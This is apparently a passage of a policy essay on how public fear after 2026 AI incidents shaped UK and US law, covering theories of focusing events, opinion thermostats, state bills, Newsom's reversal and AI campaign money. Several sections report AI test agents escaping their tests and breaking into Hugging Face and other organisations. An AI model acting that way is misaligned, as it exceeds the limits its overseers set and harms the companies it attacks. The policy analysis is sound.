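Britain has some of the best tests of AI hacking but no general law that would let the government block a dangerous model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models with their developers' cooperation. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to do so.

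A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Ministers do not have to follow its advice.

The government has concentrated more on protecting possible victims. A cybersecurity bill it introduced in November 2025 would bring large data centres and many IT suppliers under rules that already apply to essential services, and require them to report serious incidents within 24 hours. That would help a hospital whether a criminal, an AI agent or a faulty update had disabled its supplier, but it would give the government no power over the agent's developer.

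## Whether public fear has changed the law

By early December 2026, the summer's alarm had led to executive orders, proposals and voluntary promises, but almost no binding law on frontier models beyond what legislators had begun writing beforehand. Fear may still have mattered, because it can get an old bill signed or lead a governor to ask for powers he once rejected. Political scientists have three well-known accounts of how public concern turns into policy, and each implies something different about what happens next.

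### Three accounts of how concern becomes policy

#### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. He thought policy changes when people are paying attention to a problem at the same time as somebody has a solution ready and political leaders want to act. A focusing event mainly brings about the first of these conditions.

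In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain that he added "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention an event will attract.

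The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition fairly well, since it did little damage but showed that much worse was possible. The November outages did far more damage, but engineers traced the largest of them to ordinary faults, so they revealed little about AI. The outages also came too late to explain California's November plan, because Newsom had told his officials in September to deliver their recommendations by 16 November, which turned out to be the day JPMorgan Chase's customers had trouble with their accounts.

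If Birkland is right, officials should have been busiest soon after July, particularly where someone had a solution ready. But a single event is seldom enough. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that opportunities for new policy usually open as experience of a problem accumulates, including in neighbouring places. So the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta may have mattered as much as the first break-in.

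#### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that public attention to most domestic crises follows a regular cycle of rising interest and then "increasing boredom", whether or not the problem itself has changed. At first, people are alarmed by the problem and enthusiastic about solving it. Their interest gradually declines once they realise what a solution would cost.

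Strict AI rules could slow development, raise prices or shrink the lead over China. If Downs is right, support for such rules should weaken once people start to notice these effects. Five months is too short to tell whether this has begun.

A fall in interest wouldn't necessarily undo what governments had already done. Once an agency exists, its staff and the people it serves have reasons to defend it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In the five policy areas where comparison was possible, such activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it.

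New York's new AI office could survive a loss of public interest. California's shutdown power is more vulnerable because it is only a proposal, and the legislature may not finish considering it until late 2027.

#### The thermostat

A thermostat calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, suggested that voters react to government in much the same way. If P* is the amount of policy the public wants and P is the amount it has, the demand for more is

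R = P* − P.

Suppose the strictness of AI regulation runs from 0 to 100, and voters want 60 but the law provides 20, leaving an unmet demand of 40. A new law that raises strictness to 35 would reduce that gap to 25. But if a frightening break-in meanwhile raised what voters wanted to 80, the unmet demand would be 45, and a pollster would find more people calling for regulation even though the government had acted.

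Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about public spending between 1977 and 1991. He measured support for more spending as the share of people who said the government spent too little minus the share who said it spent too much. When Congress raised the defence budget by 1%, this measure fell by about 2.7 points. When it raised spending on social programmes taken together by 1%, the measure fell by about 0.18 points. Wlezien attributed this difference to people hearing much less about social budgets than about defence.

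AI safety law is probably more like a social budget in this respect. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but Annenberg's surveys found that the share of Americans who thought government had done too little to regulate AI did not fall between spring and summer. This is only weak evidence against Wlezien's model, since few people outside California are likely to have heard of SB 53.

Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, connect the thermostat mainly with partisan issues, and AI may be becoming a partisan issue. According to an AP report carried by Boston 25 News, Democrats have grown more alarmed over the past few years and Republicans less concerned. If the trend continues, a strict federal law might meet or exceed many Republicans' demand for regulation while leaving many Democrats wanting more.

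### What legislators had drafted before July

Events in July can't have caused a bill written in June, so the table separates the origin of the main measures from what happened to them later.

| Measure | Origin | After the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Newsom proposed stricter rules |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Due to take effect January 2027 |
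| California's auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Introduced February 2025 | Signed by 10 September 2026 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Introduced September 2025 | Not enacted |
| Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports | Withdrawn earlier in 2026 | Sponsor plans to reintroduce it |
| Massachusetts bill on independent testing | Had Anthropic's support by 26 June 2026 | Still under debate in September |
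| Federal rules for frontier models | Draft published 4 June 2026 | Introduced 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, no floor vote |

The FRONTIER Act is a borderline case of public fear changing the law. Its sponsors introduced it three days after OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They might have shortened the deadline for incident reports in that time, but they could hardly have written the whole bill.

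Public alarm began before July. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock noticed federal officials changing their tone after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so an earlier scare could have influenced measures that the summer's events did not.

Newsom's September order, the other governors' recent orders, the White House accord and Lori Trahan's stronger version of the federal bill all came after the break-ins. By early December, none had created an enforceable duty for AI developers. California's two auditor laws are the clearest candidates for laws that the summer's alarm helped bring into force, but developers can comply with both without hiring an auditor.

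### Newsom in 2024 and 2026

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked for several of its main provisions two years later. Polls offer only weak evidence that public fear caused this change. In Gallup's surveys, Americans were no more likely in 2026 than in 2023, the year before the veto, to say that AI does more harm than good. People may have been thinking about AI more often, but Gallup's question doesn't measure that.

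Among other changes, the evidence had become much stronger. In 2024, nobody could point to hundreds of AI agents attacking a real company. A careful governor could reasonably have changed his mind about a kill switch because of the new evidence, even if no voter had been afraid.

The AI companies' positions had also changed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic cautiously concluded that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. In 2026 both companies endorsed the auditor bills and said they would accept outside evaluators. Curi noted that Newsom's position on kill switches also matched work the leading developers were already doing. The governor could now ask for these measures without facing opposition from the whole industry.

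SB 53 already required safety plans that an auditor could check, and California had an office to receive companies' reports. In 2024, Newsom would have had to create all of this at once.

Finally, Newsom risked less in 2026 than he would have by signing SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on companies and made him responsible for the consequences. In September 2026 he asked for recommendations, and by November he was proposing a bill that his successor would have to sign, enforce and defend. He did change his position, but comparing a veto with a proposal probably exaggerates the change.

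### The states and Congress

California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws while Congress passed none. Fear alone can't explain the difference, because the states and Congress faced the same national mood. The concern also extended beyond the states that acted. According to the Cato Institute, 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi agreed that AI would hurt society.

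Political conditions explain more of the difference between the states and the federal government. All three states with such laws have Democratic governors and legislatures, so a bill needs agreement within only one party. A federal bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who called the warnings a hoax. The federal government had the public attention and draft legislation that Kingdon thought necessary, but not the political will.

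Comparing Congress with California is also slightly unfair to Congress, because it sets the only national legislature against one of the most active in the country. Only three of the 50 states (6%) had passed such a law, so if Congress had been as likely to act as an average state, it would still most probably have passed nothing.

Curi reported more than 600 AI bills in 47 state legislatures, 24% more than the year before. But many concern subjects like children's safety and fraud, and the yearly increase doesn't show how many legislators were responding to the summer's events.

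### How long earlier disasters took to change the law

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution. The deadlock ended with a new law in August 1990, about 17 months after the spill. The same interval after the Hugging Face break-in would end in December 2027.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 is a closer comparison. It cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The reliability rules for the American grid were largely voluntary at the time, and investigators found that FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the failure began, had broken several of them. Industry groups and experts had been asking Congress for enforceable rules since the late 1990s. Congress approved them two years after the blackout, and they became binding in June 2007.

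Regulators moved much faster when they already had the necessary powers. Five weeks after the flash crash of May 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. In May 2021, criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, to shut down. Within three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to start reporting cyberattacks.

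No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier models, so regulating them would first require a new law. The lack of a federal law by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that public fear has failed. But public attention can also fail to produce legislation. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which often dominate the news without changing the law because each side of a bitter dispute uses them to promote its own explanation. The same could happen with AI if the debate becomes more partisan.

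### Other explanations

#### Support from the companies

Company support helps explain which bills succeed. The auditor bills that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed became law, and both placed little burden on the companies. Before the July break-in, Anthropic backed the Massachusetts bill, which would require independent tests of models every four months. OpenAI supported a narrower version and, according to Curi, changed its position on California's bills only in September.

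OpenAI changed its position after its agents had embarrassed it and the public had become alarmed, so its support may be partly a result of fear. If Massachusetts legislators pass the stricter bill over OpenAI's objections, company support will look less important than it did in California.

#### Presidential ambition

Newsom, JB Pritzker of Illinois and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, all possible candidates for president in 2028, spoke about AI safety within two days in September. Former Vice President Kamala Harris called for slower development of advanced AI that week, and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona promised a bill to make AI companies pay into a fund for workers.

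Their ambitions probably explain the rush. But ambitious politicians choose subjects they expect voters to care about, so public fear may affect the law partly through their ambition. Oddly, voters gave these politicians little reason to hurry. In an October poll by The New York Times and Siena, which the Cato Institute cites, less than 1% named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. The candidates may have been looking ahead to a primary in which the issue matters more, or trying to seem competent while Trump seemed careless.

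#### Campaign money and the Alex Bores case

Two groups of AI donors prepared to spend heavily on the 2026 elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can spend unlimited money but may not coordinate its advertising with a candidate. Public First Action, which favours more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

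Their best-known contest was over Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a safely Democratic district in Manhattan and lost the primary on 23 June 2026. The spending records complicate the common account that AI companies defeated him by spending millions.

| Source of money | Position | Reported by 10 June | Final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big, part of Leading the Future's network | Against Bores | $6.5 million | $8.2 million |
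| Jobs and Democracy PAC, indirectly funded by Anthropic | For Bores | $3.9 million | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and safety supporters | For Bores | | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For his opponent, Micah Lasher | | At least $10 million |

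The June figures come from the Federal Election Commission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) for Think Big and its matching report for Jobs and Democracy PAC. Think Big's final total comes from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and the other amounts come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

Groups concerned with AI safety spent more than twice as much to help Bores as Leading the Future's network spent to stop him. With Bloomberg's money included, outside spending on the two sides was roughly equal. About 70% of the money from Jobs and Democracy PAC came in the last two weeks, when many voters had probably made up their minds.

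Lasher won by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted. He had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and of Governor Hochul, so he might well have won without any AI money. Traders on the betting market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race, and 31% on the day before the vote. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him famous, but he might also have gained more ground without them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the records.

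The voters who rejected Bores weren't clearly rejecting AI regulation. The advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, a data analysis company that worked on immigration enforcement. Lasher supported a national halt to data centre construction and said in his victory speech that he would not take instructions from either AI camp. Staff at the AI companies didn't all agree with their bosses. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $57,500 in donations to Bores from OpenAI employees and $186,000 from Anthropic employees.

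The money may have had more effect on other politicians. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Bores warned the attacks would deter lawmakers from regulating AI. Think Big spent 43% of its $18.8 million in election advertising opposing him, and it supported the other 16 candidates on its list. The crypto industry used a similar method in 2024, when its super PAC spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio.

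Some local candidates feared the same treatment, but governors and presidential hopefuls became bolder over the following months. The primary also took place before the break-ins, so its result can't show whether money could defeat a candidate who campaigned on AI safety afterward.

### Would these rules protect a power grid or a payment system?

Most of the new measures require AI developers to publish plans, accept audits or report incidents. These rules are a sensible response to AI agents escaping from tests. Keith reported that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before requiring one. A good starting point would be to measure whether agents can escape from tests.

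These rules would do much less for a water company. A report to a state office protects the company only if officials pass on the warning in time. An audit in San Francisco won't stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, and it wouldn't have prevented the Microsoft outage, the failure at Chase or the grounding of American flights.

Security duties on operators would help against disruption whatever its cause. For example, a rule against default passwords would close one of the main routes that AI models took in Booz Allen's tests, which human hackers can also use. Rules could also require utilities to keep manual controls and practise restoring service, and banks to show that they can operate without any one AI supplier.

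The United States already has some of these duties, but they vary by sector. The law that followed the 2003 blackout led to mandatory cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid, with large fines for violations. Water systems have no equivalent national standards. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water industry groups challenged it in court.

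I think security duties on operators would protect power, water and payments better than any of the frontier AI laws over the next few years. They are harder to impose because the country has tens of thousands of water systems, many with a handful of staff and no money for new equipment, but only a few frontier developers. An AI model that can find unknown flaws might also get into a utility that had followed every rule. Rules for developers are therefore still worthwhile, especially for addressing the fear of AI acting alone.

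Rules for developers also have a political advantage. DeLeo and colleagues observe that the way people describe a problem narrows the solutions they consider. After a summer of stories about rogue agents, the companies that built them were the obvious ones to blame. Replacing old pump controllers is a less exciting solution, and Downs would expect customers to lose interest once they saw the cost on their water bills.

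### Haste, large companies and the cost of waiting

Critics worry that frightened legislators write bad laws. Disasters create pressure on politicians to "do something", as Birkland (2009) put it, and a new law doesn't prove that anyone has learned from the event. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, in July 2002, a month after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argued that research available at the time gave little support to several of the act's main requirements. She later proposed that laws passed in a crisis should expire unless legislators renew them.

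The charge of haste is weak for most of the AI measures. Californians had been arguing about audits and kill switches since early 2024, and experts had studied the subject for Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047 and before SB 53. The charge is more plausible for the power to limit AI that builds AI, which had no counterpart in SB 1047, and for the details of any emergency order.

Regulation may also help large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found some evidence for this in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), a study of Europe's 2018 privacy law. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market was 17% more concentrated, partly because websites tended to keep Google and Facebook. AI companies' support for safety bills deserves some suspicion for this reason.

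The AI laws protect small companies by placing the heaviest duties on developers with hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in revenue. This leaves the laws open to the objection Newsom raised in 2024, that a small developer's model might be just as dangerous. Legislators can't fully address that objection while also sparing small companies.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The legal scholar John Coffee argued in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that well-organised industries usually defeat reform in quiet times, so the period after a crisis may be the only chance to pass it. Legislators can correct a flawed law later, but if they hold out for a perfect one, they may never get to vote on it. Newsom acknowledged the danger of waiting even when he vetoed SB 1047.

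The 2003 blackout supports this argument. Experts had identified the weakness of voluntary rules years earlier, but Congress acted on their advice only after the disaster. Enforceable rules might not have prevented the blackout, but FirstEnergy would have had a much stronger reason to follow them. AI companies now work under similar voluntary commitments, and their test agents' break-ins at organisations have so far caused little harm.
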